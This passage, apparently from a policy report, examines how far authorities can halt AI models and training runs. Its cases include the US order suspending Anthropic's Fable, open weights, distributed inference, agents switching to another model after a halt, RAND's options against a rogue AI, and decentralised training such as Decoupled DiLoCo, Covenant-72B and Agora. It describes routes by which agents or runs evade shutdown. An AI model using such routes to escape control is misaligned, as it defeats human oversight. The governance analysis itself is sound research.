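By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flagged harmless coding work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos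 AI models*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

The order affected other companies too. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government may therefore be able to halt some later models just by asking, before they have any users.

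The order did not require anyone to delete weights or switch off chips. Anthropic kept the whole model and could bring it back online within a day of receiving permission. The order worked very well as a pause in a public service, but it would not have protected anyone from thieves who already had the weights or from the developer's own use of the model.

### One company with the only copy

The halt was quick because Anthropic held the weights and controlled every route to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access through their cloud platforms, but only by arrangement with Anthropic, so a single letter to the company was enough. Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey, because it is an American company with federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the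 risk of the government switching off its models at will could itself have troubled investors.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter would have achieved much less. Anthropic could have removed the files from its website and closed its service, but everyone who had downloaded the weights in those three days would still have had a working model. They could have passed on copies or trained the model further to remove its safeguards. Fable's classifiers would not have helped, because Anthropic runs them separately from the model, and someone running a private copy can leave them out.

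The order would also have had a weaker legal basis if the model's weights had been published. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and this defence would be much stronger for published weights than for Fable's private ones. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is plausible even for Fable.

The main argument against this pessimism is Kryś and colleagues' point that serving a large model to many people still takes expensive hardware in data centres, whose owners an authority can order to stop. Commerce would need to write to each host instead of one developer, but a popular model might have only dozens of large hosts.

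This reply holds for a service with many users, but not for a group that wants the model for its own purposes, which needs only one of the small nodes described earlier. The largest open models have weights of about one terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a node of 16 chips has 1,280 gigabytes, enough for one copy of the model and some working data. If each node can answer 100 people at a time, a service with a million people using it at any moment would need 10,000 nodes, or 160,000 chips, and nobody could run that many unnoticed.

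The strongest open models of late 2026 are roughly this size, so the reply is right about mass services but not about small groups of attackers. Smaller models don't need a data centre. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop. The foreign military intelligence services that Lutnick named as the danger in his letter can also use data centres in their own countries, where American orders to hosts have no force.

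Anthropic's own tests included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable finding, and reproduced the one exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order took away a capability from Fable's users that anyone with a copy of an open model still had. The comparison covers only what the bypass exposed. Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5, without the classifiers, was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so in June there was still an advantage for the order to protect, which would disappear if an open model caught up. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they think governments can regulate its use at home.

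### Inference shared among many computers

Hosts are a useful control point because each keeps a complete model on its own machines. The peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues describe could remove this control point by splitting the model among their members.

A language model is a stack of layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. Ten people could each hold a tenth of the stack on their own computers. The first computer runs the prompt through its layers and sends the result to the next. The last computer produces a word fragment and sends it back to the first, and the process repeats. The results are small enough to send over an ordinary internet connection, but the delay is a bigger constraint. If each computer and its connection take 50 milliseconds, one fragment takes half a second. A person could read along at that speed, but an agent that needs 50,000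 fragments for a task would take about seven hours. The network can handle many requests at once, so it could serve a fair number of users who can accept the delay.

No participant in such a network needs expensive hardware or runs the whole model. An authority that found one participant would find only a tenth of the model. The network would still stop if everyone holding any one part went offline. If 20 people held each part, an authority would have to find only the 20 who held the same part, out of 200 participants. But when the weights are public, anyone can download the missing part and replace them. Shared inference is therefore much harder to halt when the weights are published.

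Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers were working on decentralised inference, but did not claim that anyone had made it competitive with a data centre. For most users, a commercial host will be faster and probably cheaper. Peer-to-peer inference matters mainly for people commercial hosts won't serve, including those who want a model that a government has banned.

### Agents that can change models

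Halting a model may also fail to halt an agent that uses it. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The program sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, the model replies with the next action, and the program carries it out and reports the result. The notes, passwords and unfinished work are stored on the computer running the program, while the model can be on a server thousands of kilometres away. Switching to another model may take a change to a single line in a settings file.

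Many companies set up their software to switch to a second model when the first is unavailable. After the June order, the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that called the two models and to consider disabling or rerouting it. This precaution is sensible for an honest business, and it kept work going during the halt. An agent doing harm could keep working in the same way. It might perform worse with a weaker model, and the new model might refuse a task that the old one accepted, but withdrawing the old model would not have stopped the agent.

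OpenAI's Control Room avoids this problem inside one company because it cuts off a job from every model the job uses, whereas the Commerce order made one model unavailable to all jobs. To stop a particular agent across several companies, an authority would need to get every company to recognise the agent and refuse its requests, or reach the computer running the agent's program. Neither approach helps much if the agent has its own copy of an open model and can move between rented or stolen machines.

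### Options against a system that nobody controls

If an AI system is confined to one known building, cutting the building's power or network connection is easy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, examines three responses to a system that has already spread around the world and that no owner can switch off. Vermeer found all three costly and uncertain.

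One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area, but covering most of the world's computers would take many explosions. How much equipment would fail is uncertain, and shielded data centres with their own generators might survive. The harm to people could be enormous, since water supplies, hospitals and food distribution depend on electricity. Another nuclear power might also take the detonations for the start of a war.

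Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange routing information, so a worldwide shutdown would require most of their operators to cooperate or someone to disrupt the networks by force. A shutdown would halt much of the world economy and cut off the people trying to organise the response. Copies of the system would keep running on their own machines and could reconnect when the internet came back.

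The last option is to fight the system with other software. Vermeer discusses simple self-copying programs that would compete with the system for computing power, and a more capable "hunter-killer" AI that would find and disable it. This approach might spare most of the world's infrastructure, but nobody knows whether it would work, and developers would have to build and test the software before the emergency. To work, the software would have to spread quickly through computers whose owners had not agreed to it, and the government that released it might be unable to recall it.

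## One developer training across several data centres

A large AI company sometimes trains one model at several data centres, mostly because it can't get enough electricity at one site. The company still controls every machine, so it can stop the run. But spreading the run out makes it harder for anyone else to stop it by closing data centres, and Google's latest training method makes this harder still.

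### Why developers spread a run

Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, many times what they used in 2025. Few places can supply that much. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would take some work, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

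Permitting is part of the problem, as requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also wary of building power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than expected. Several smaller customers in different regions would be easier to replace. A company can generate its own power for a while, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than one gigawatt off the grid.

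A company that spreads a run across several sites needs permits and skilled workers in each place, and its engineers have to keep distant machines working together. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to combine distant ones only when they have no other option. A later article listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, so companies may reach that point later than the projections suggest.

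Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but neither company has disclosed how far apart the centres were, and they may have been close together. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps on one campus. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network that joins nearby buildings into one cluster, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs no longer fits into one building. An authority could treat such a campus as a single site if the buildings share a power supply.

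Training over long distances is more recent. In May 2025 Nvidia tested it with a model of 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network of large data centres in different regions that can train a model together. It has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies, according to the analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across data centres as increasingly common, although its two examples date from 2023 and 2024. Outsiders know little about the distances between the machines used to train the leading models of 2026.

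### A ten-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI's study describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites. Each data centre would sit beside a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, in the eastern United States between Illinois and Georgia. A 4,800-kilometre fibre-optic network would connect them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which in 100 days could do 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

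The sites would use ordinary synchronous training, in which they average their gradients after every step. The main question is whether they would spend too long waiting for one another. Epoch AI calculates this as follows:

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in batches of 1.1 billion. This takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step can last 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.
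2. Epoch AI allows communication to add at most 5 per cent to the training time, which is about 250 milliseconds per step.
3. A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network.
4. The model has 72 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, one exchange is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Neighbouring sites with a connection of 6 petabits per second can transfer this in about 190 milliseconds.
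5. The total is just under 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit.

Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the server racks.

The least certain assumption is the batch size. Beyond a certain size, larger batches improve training very little, and Epoch AI estimated that size by extrapolating from earlier research. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the limit for the imagined model were 110 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, each step would last about half a second. The signal's travel time alone would then use up the 5 per cent allowance, however much bandwidth the company bought. The company would have to accept a slower run, overlap communication with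 computing, or average the copies less often. Epoch AI also acknowledges that these particular power plants probably wouldn't all be available.

A run like this would be easy to interrupt because every site has to contribute to every step. Closing one would stall the other 22 until the company removed the closed site from the network.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Hardware faults can stall a synchronous run in the same way, and they become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way to keep training through such failures. It builds on DiLoCo, in which every copy of the model still had to wait for the others at each merge. The new version removes that wait:

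1. The company divides its chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data.
2. The software divides the weights into 24 fragments and merges one fragment at each step. Merging the whole model therefore takes 24 steps, and the network never has to carry all of it at once.
3. After each step, every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
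4. A central program called the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits slightly longer so that slower learners can take part.
5. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported and averages their changes. Any learner that did not report has a weight of zero.
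6. The syncer updates the shared fragment and sends it to the learners, which continue training in the meantime.

In step 5, a learner's weight in the average is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose a healthy learner has processed 24 batches of a million tokens each since the last merge. A slow learner that has processed 12 such batches gets half as much weight. A learner that has lost half its chips and processed 24 batches of half a million tokens each gets a quarter as much.

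A learner that drops out briefly catches up by receiving the new fragments. If it has been away longer, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner before rejoining.

### Google's experiments

The team simulated failures in clusters much larger than the one it used. A program generated a schedule of random chip failures, and the training software reduced its batches to match the chips that would have been missing. The team measured "goodput", the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training.

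| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, unable to continue without failed chips | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, able to drop failed chips and continue | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent. The 58 per cent is a fairer comparison, because developers already have software that can drop failed chips.

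The failures did little harm to model quality. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using the failure schedule for 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 per cent on seven text tests and 58.6 on seven image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a synchronous run without failures. The largest models compared for quality had 9 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

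The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in one data centre, while synchronous training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

Another experiment is more relevant to closing a site, because whole learners left the run for long periods. The team wanted to use chips that are available only at certain times of day, so it kept four learners running throughout and temporarily added up to 12 more. When the extra learners left, the run lost as much as three-quarters of its computing power but continued on the remaining four. The finished model was about as good as one trained with four learners from start to finish.

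### Closing three of eight sites

When a learner stops reporting, the syncer continues without it, whether the cause is a power fault or the police closing the building. A method that companies adopt to survive hardware failures can therefore also survive a partial shutdown.

Suppose a company trains a model at eight equal sites, with one learner at each, and expects the run to take 80 days. An authority closes three sites on day 40. The syncer is at one of the other five.

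The run continues at five-eighths of its former speed, so the remaining 40 days of work take 64 days and the model is finished on day 104. The company loses only the work that the three closed sites had done since their last merge, which is at most 24 steps, or two minutes of work if each step takes 5 seconds. As with the original DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model, so the authority would also need to secure the copies at the three sites it closed.

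The company may also want to reassign the training data meant for the closed sites. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tested a way to do this with DiLoCo on three supercomputers. Each site borrowed blocks of data, and the system took back unfinished blocks when a site left. Sites left four times during the run, and the system didn't lose any blocks or use any twice. The resulting model was much worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2, so the test shows only that the data tracking works.

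With synchronous training, the closure would stop the whole run within seconds, because the other five sites would be waiting for results from the missing three. But the company could remove those three from the run and restart from its latest checkpoint. If it saved a checkpoint every hour, it would lose up to an hour's work plus the time needed to restart. After that it would also train at five-eighths speed and finish on about day 104. The stop would probably be short unless the company cooperated or the authority quickly closed the other sites.

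A synchronous run would be harder to restart if the company had split the model between sites, with some layers at each. The remaining sites would need to load the missing layers from a checkpoint and have enough memory to hold them.

Closing seven of the eight sites would stretch the last 40 days of work to 320 days. That delay might be enough for the authority, but only if the company can't replace the lost computing. Decoupled DiLoCo lets new learners join during a run, including ones with a different generation of chips, so the company could rent computing elsewhere and recover its speed.

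Closing the site with the syncer would do more damage. The learners could continue separately, but their copies of the model would diverge. However, the syncer runs on ordinary processors and saves its own checkpoints, so the company could probably restart it at another site. Google mainly tested failures among the learners and assumed that the syncer would keep running.

A company could also use the quorum to make its run easier to stop. If it required reports from six of the eight sites, closing three would stop all merging. The higher quorum would also make the run more vulnerable to ordinary faults and delays. In a test with chips of different speeds, goodput was 84 per cent when all eight learners had to report and 100 per cent with a quorum of one. The run would stay stopped only if the company kept the setting after the authority closed the sites, when it might have a strong reason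 to change it.

Data centres in a reinforcement learning run may do different work. *TensorHub* (2026) describes an arrangement, based on production use, in which one data centre updates the model's weights and another runs the model to generate attempts at problems. Closing the site that updates the weights would stop the learning, but the other site would still have a recent, working copy of the model. If the site generating attempts were closed instead, the training site would be short of new attempts unless it generated its own.

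### An order to the company

One company controls the whole run, which is the best reason not to exaggerate these difficulties. Google manages all the learners and the syncer through one system, Pathways, and could presumably use it to end the run everywhere. An authority that can give the company orders doesn't need to send anyone to eight buildings to stop the run, although it may want inspectors at each one to check that the company has obeyed.

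A government should also have little trouble finding the company. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design uses about 300 megawatts and could hold about 110,000 GPUs. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, argue that each data centre would still be too large to hide. They told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough computing to train a leading model, even if they combine several sites. They also argue that cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. If a developer split its run between several cloud companies, each would see only part of it, but a government could require them to share information.

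Transformer gives the construction of fibre-optic cables as another sign that officials could look for. This is a good sign of synchronous training, which needs enormous bandwidth, but a weaker one of Decoupled DiLoCo. Google's 12-billion-weight run used only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing connections between data centres. A much larger model would need more bandwidth, but the company might not have to lay new cables.

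Other designs could give authorities an additional place to intervene. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes using special equipment inside the network to combine updates from different sites, so that training can stay close to synchronous. Whoever operated that network could stop the updates from being combined without entering any site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. A company that spreads a run only to get more power seems unlikely to make it undetectable, because it has no reason to use very small sites. Epoch AI notes that dividing its imagined run among more than 1,000 sites would bring little benefit, except perhaps concealment, so the warning is more plausible for a developer that wants to hide its training.

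### Sites in several countries

An order to the company may not be enough if some of its sites are abroad. Suppose four of the eight sites are in the company's home country and the other four are split evenly between two other countries. The home government can order the company to stop all eight, and the company has good reason to obey if its executives, money and most of its staff are in that country. The US order to Anthropic similarly cut off users around the world through a company in the United States.

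But a host government might want the run to continue. It could forbid the local operator from shutting down, or take over the two data centres itself. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the weights and optimiser state would already be there. If the host government could also obtain the software, the data and enough skilled staff, it could finish the run at a quarter of the original speed, taking 160 days instead of 40. The home government might block shipments of new chips, but the chips already installed would keep working.

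A host government that wants the run to stop is in a weaker position. It can close the two sites on its territory, but the run would continue at the other six at three-quarters of its original speed. The last 40 days of work would then take about 53, giving the government about 13 more days to persuade the company or the other governments to stop the run at the remaining sites, unless the company found replacement chips sooner.

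Each government may also know less about the run than if all the computing were in its own country. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists spreading a run across jurisdictions among the practices that weaken detection based on one site's high power use. An official who finds two large data centres may have no legal right to ask whether the company's machines in another country are training the same model.

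A company can have legitimate reasons to train a model across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training can let countries cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad. A single company could also use foreign sites to keep each country's data within its borders.

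## Covenant-72B and Agora, two training runs open to outside contributors

A company can also train a model on machines it doesn't own. Prime Intellect, an American startup, did this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, the model with 10 billion weights mentioned earlier. The run used up to 14 servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, and only approved contributors could take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each exchange of updates between the servers took about 8 minutes. Prime Intellect coordinated the run, so a government that wanted to end it could have sent its order to one company.

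Two training runs in 2026 accepted outside contributors. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B through Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. Pluralis Research, Alexander Long's company, trained Pluralis-8B with a system called Agora. Both companies describe their runs as permissionless, but each run depended on a few organisations for essential jobs.

### How Covenant-72B worked

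Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, that took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. The contributors, called peers, each needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They repeated the following round thousands of times:

1. Each peer starts with the same complete copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
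2. The peer calculates how far its weights have moved, as in DiLoCo, and compresses the result.
3. It uploads this update to online storage run by the company Cloudflare, where the other peers can read it.
4. A program called the validator scores the updates and selects up to 20 of them.
5. Every peer downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average, so that all copies are identical again.

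The internet is fast enough to carry the updates only because the peer compresses them in step 2. The peer divides its update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk. Each number takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a chunk takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, at 32 bits per number, it would take 131,072 bits, or about 146 times as many. The peer keeps most of what it leaves out and adds it to the next round's update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually grows large enough to be sent.

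Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds per round on average, with each peer limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. That average is hard to reconcile with the size of the updates, which are about 2 gigabytes each even after compression. Downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. If the limit applied to each GPU instead of each server, the download would take about 75 seconds, close to the reported figure. A server would then need a connection of up to 4 gigabits per second, far faster than ordinary home broadband.

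An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round. At eight GPUs per peer, that is about 135 GPUs working at a time, though some peers had more than eight. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run. Anyone could join without permission, but few individuals own an eight-GPU server.

The finished model did about as well as two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

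| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as many tokens, which makes Covenant-72B's results more impressive. But the models used different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of training over the internet. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 still left Covenant-72B far behind the leading models.

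### How the validator judges strangers

An open run needs a way to reject bad work, because a peer might send random numbers or copy someone else's update to collect the reward. Covenant AI uses a system called Gauntlet for this. The validator takes a small batch of text, measures the model's error, applies one peer's update and measures the error again. The peer gets a better score the more the error falls. Testing every peer this way would take too long, so the validator tests some each round and keeps a running ranking. It also runs quicker checks on all peers, such as whether a peer's copy of the model is up to date.

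To catch copying, the validator measures how much a peer's update improves the model on the text assigned to that peer and on other text. A peer that did its own work should improve the model more on its assigned text. If the update helps more with the other text, the peer gets a negative score. The system also scales each update relative to the median size, so that no peer can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

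These checks make it harder to stop a run by sabotage, the only emergency measure Long saw against a decentralised model. A single hostile peer among 20 would have only about a twentieth of the influence, and its update would still have to pass the validator's test for usefulness. A government could rent enough servers to fill many of the 20 places and send updates that pass the test but do subtle damage. It is unclear whether Gauntlet would catch this, since lazy or faulty peers are much easier to filter out.

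### What could stop Covenant-72B

Nobody has tried withdrawing the services that the run depended on, so the consequences in this list are inferences from its design:

- Admission: peers register on Bittensor's blockchain, a public record shared among many computers. If registration closed, the current peers could continue, but nobody would replace those who left.
- Assigning work: each peer has its own share of the training text, which Covenant AI prepared and put online. Peers download it in advance, so cutting off the source would not stop them at once. Most of the text comes from a public collection of web pages, and someone else could prepare it again.
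- Judging updates: without the validator, the peers would have no agreed list of updates to apply, and the shared model would stop improving at the end of the round, at most about 21 minutes later. Another validator might take over, since Bittensor allows up to 64 in each subnet, a section of the network with its own task and rules, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*.
- Exchanging updates: every update passes through Cloudflare's storage. If Cloudflare closed the accounts, the merging would stop just as quickly, until the peers agreed on another storage company.
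- Checkpoints: every peer has the complete weights, and Covenant AI published intermediate and final checkpoints. Nobody can take these back.
- Software: Covenant AI's team adjusted the training settings during the run. When too few peers took part, it lengthened the schedule, and when progress slowed, it made the shared updates smaller. Without the team, the peers could have continued with the old settings, probably with worse results.
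- Rewards: Bittensor pays peers in its token, TAO. Without payment, peers would have little reason to keep expensive servers running, though some might continue for a while in the hope of being paid later.

An authority could therefore have interrupted the run within minutes by going to Cloudflare or whoever operated the validator. The run was also easy to find, because its peers were on a public blockchain. But the blockchain identifies peers only by number, and a number can pass from one participant to another. Cloudflare would probably have known more about who the peers were.

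Keeping the run stopped would have been much harder. Any peer could have continued alone from its own copy, at about a seventeenth of the speed. If the run had 30 days left, one peer would have needed nearly 17 months to finish it, but a new group of 17 peers could have finished in 30 days. They would not have needed Bittensor's permission or payments.

### The Bittensor dispute

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over a network presented as decentralised, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI accused Steeves of suspending its emissions (the newly created tokens that reward work on a subnet), restricting its moderation rights and selling tokens to pressure it.

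Steeves denied this the next day, saying he had no power to suspend emissions and had not forced Covenant AI out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. People close to Steeves announced plans to tie ownership of a subnet more closely to tokens the owner locks up.

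If Covenant AI is right, one person could cut off the pay of everyone working on a training run. Even if Steeves is right that he can't, control of the network is still centralised. CVJ.CH reports that an organisation called the Opentensor Foundation controls Bittensor's blockchain, which uses "proof of authority", meaning that only approved computers may add entries. The foundation could presumably refuse to record registrations or payments, or a court could order it to refuse. This might destroy confidence in the network, so the foundation has a strong reason to resist, but it would still be able to do it.

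Payments can also stop without anyone ordering it. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, a subnet receives emissions only if investors put more money into it than they take out. After a cut in December 2025, Bittensor issued 3,600 TAO a day for the whole network, worth about $1.1 million at the $294 price The Block gave on the night of Covenant AI's announcement. TAO had fallen 15 per cent before partly recovering, so contributors' rewards lost value regardless of who was telling the truth.

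By April, Covenant-72B was finished and its weights were public, so the dispute could not affect it. A similar dispute in the middle of a run might have driven many peers away, but each would still have had a complete copy of the model.

### How Agora divides a model

Pluralis chose a different design, in which no contributor has the whole model. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion weights in 32 layers, which Agora divides into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's GPU holds one stage, and several machines hold copies of the same one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a training step as follows:

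1. A program called a trainer, which has no weights and needs no GPU, sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage.
2. That machine runs its layers and returns the result. The trainer sends it to a machine in the second stage, and so on to the seventh, which compares the model's predictions with the text.
3. The trainer goes back through the same machines in reverse order, so that each can work out how to change its own weights.
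4. Once the machines in a stage have together processed 2,048 pieces of text, each updates its copy of the stage. This takes about 50 seconds.
5. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage average 5 per cent of their weights. They take a different 5 per cent each time and cover the whole stage in 400 steps, or about five and a half hours.

Sending results between stages would normally overload a home connection. For one piece of text, the result at each boundary is 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis therefore built the model so that a machine can reconstruct each set of 5,120 numbers from about 51. This reduces the traffic a hundredfold and the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

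The Agora run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. It took 3.08 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's total and half of INTELLECT-1's. The 330 contributed machines belonged to 176 operators and mostly had gaming or workstation GPUs. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

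Avraham and colleagues judge the model by its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rather than by benchmark scores. The loss ended at 2.41. They also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower. The reference model used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not of compression. In a separate test with a model of about one billion weights, the compression between stages did not visibly worsen the results.

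Losing contributors did little harm to the training run. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the training loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. An authority that found and shut down a large group of contributors would probably have disrupted training no more than this.

### Pluralis's control of Agora

Contributors could join only through the Authorizer, a service that Pluralis ran. It checked that a machine was fast enough, that other machines could reach it, and that it ran an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. It then assigned the machine to whichever stage needed more capacity. Pluralis allowed 60 contributors at a time, so most applicants had to wait. Clients at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and 208 got in after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Pluralis calls this permissionless because any suitable machine could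 apply, but the word describes Bittensor's registration better.

The Authorizer issues each admitted machine a signed digital credential. When two machines connect, each checks the signature on the other's credential and makes the other prove that the credential belongs to it. They do this without contacting the Authorizer, so it doesn't become a bottleneck. The credential check verifies a machine's identity but not the quality of its work. Unlike Gauntlet, Agora doesn't score each update, and it relies largely on the software check at admission.

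The credentials expire after a short time, so Pluralis can remove any contributor and their machines from the training run by refusing to renew their credential.

As with Covenant-72B, the last column of this table is inference:

| Function | Arrangement in the Pluralis-8B run | Likely result of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The Authorizer admits machines and renews credentials | No newcomers, and current members drop out as their credentials expire |
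| Assigning work | The Authorizer assigns stages, and trainers send text to the machines | Training stops for lack of text if the trainers stop |
| First and last stages | Only Pluralis's machines run them | Training stops at once |
| Merging updates | Only Pluralis's machines calculate the averages | Copies drift apart, and contributors' software soon shuts itself down |
| Checkpoints | Pluralis's machines save them to cloud storage every 500 steps | New contributors cannot load their stage |
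| Software | Pluralis publishes the code, and the Authorizer rejects outdated or altered versions | Existing copies still work, but nobody can require an update |
| Rewards | Contributors get a score and a public ranking | Probably little change |

The contributors' software would shut down because each machine quits automatically after failing in two of three consecutive averaging rounds. The rounds are about 17 minutes apart, so most machines would leave within an hour. Pluralis added this rule to keep faulty machines from damaging the model, but it also makes Agora fail-closed to some extent.

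To simulate failures in its tests, Pluralis built a more direct way to shut machines down. An operator could write a signal to the directory that the machines use to find one another, which made chosen machines quit. If the public software responded to such a signal, Pluralis could stop contributors remotely within moments. A contributor could remove that feature, but the Authorizer is designed to reject altered software.

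The paper acknowledges that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and that the company's goal is a protocol with no central orchestration. An order to Pluralis would have stopped the run, just as an order to Prime Intellect would have stopped INTELLECT-1. It would also have been easy to find out who was involved, since Pluralis kept a database of contributors' accounts and showed the run's progress on a public website.

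Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved checkpoints from them, so it could presumably have put the whole model together at any time. The paper's claim that no single party ever has the full weights is true of the contributors, but harder to accept for Pluralis.

After an order to stop, Pluralis could have resumed training from its checkpoints, as OpenAI did after its pauses. The contributors could not have resumed without Pluralis, because they held only the five middle stages. These left out 12 of the 32 layers and the parts that turn text into numbers and back. Agora was easier to stop than Covenant-72B, and easier to keep stopped, mainly because it was less decentralised.

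### Weights that no participant holds

Pluralis wants later models to exist only inside the network, so that not even the company has a complete copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for such a system, a task Long had previously left to future work.

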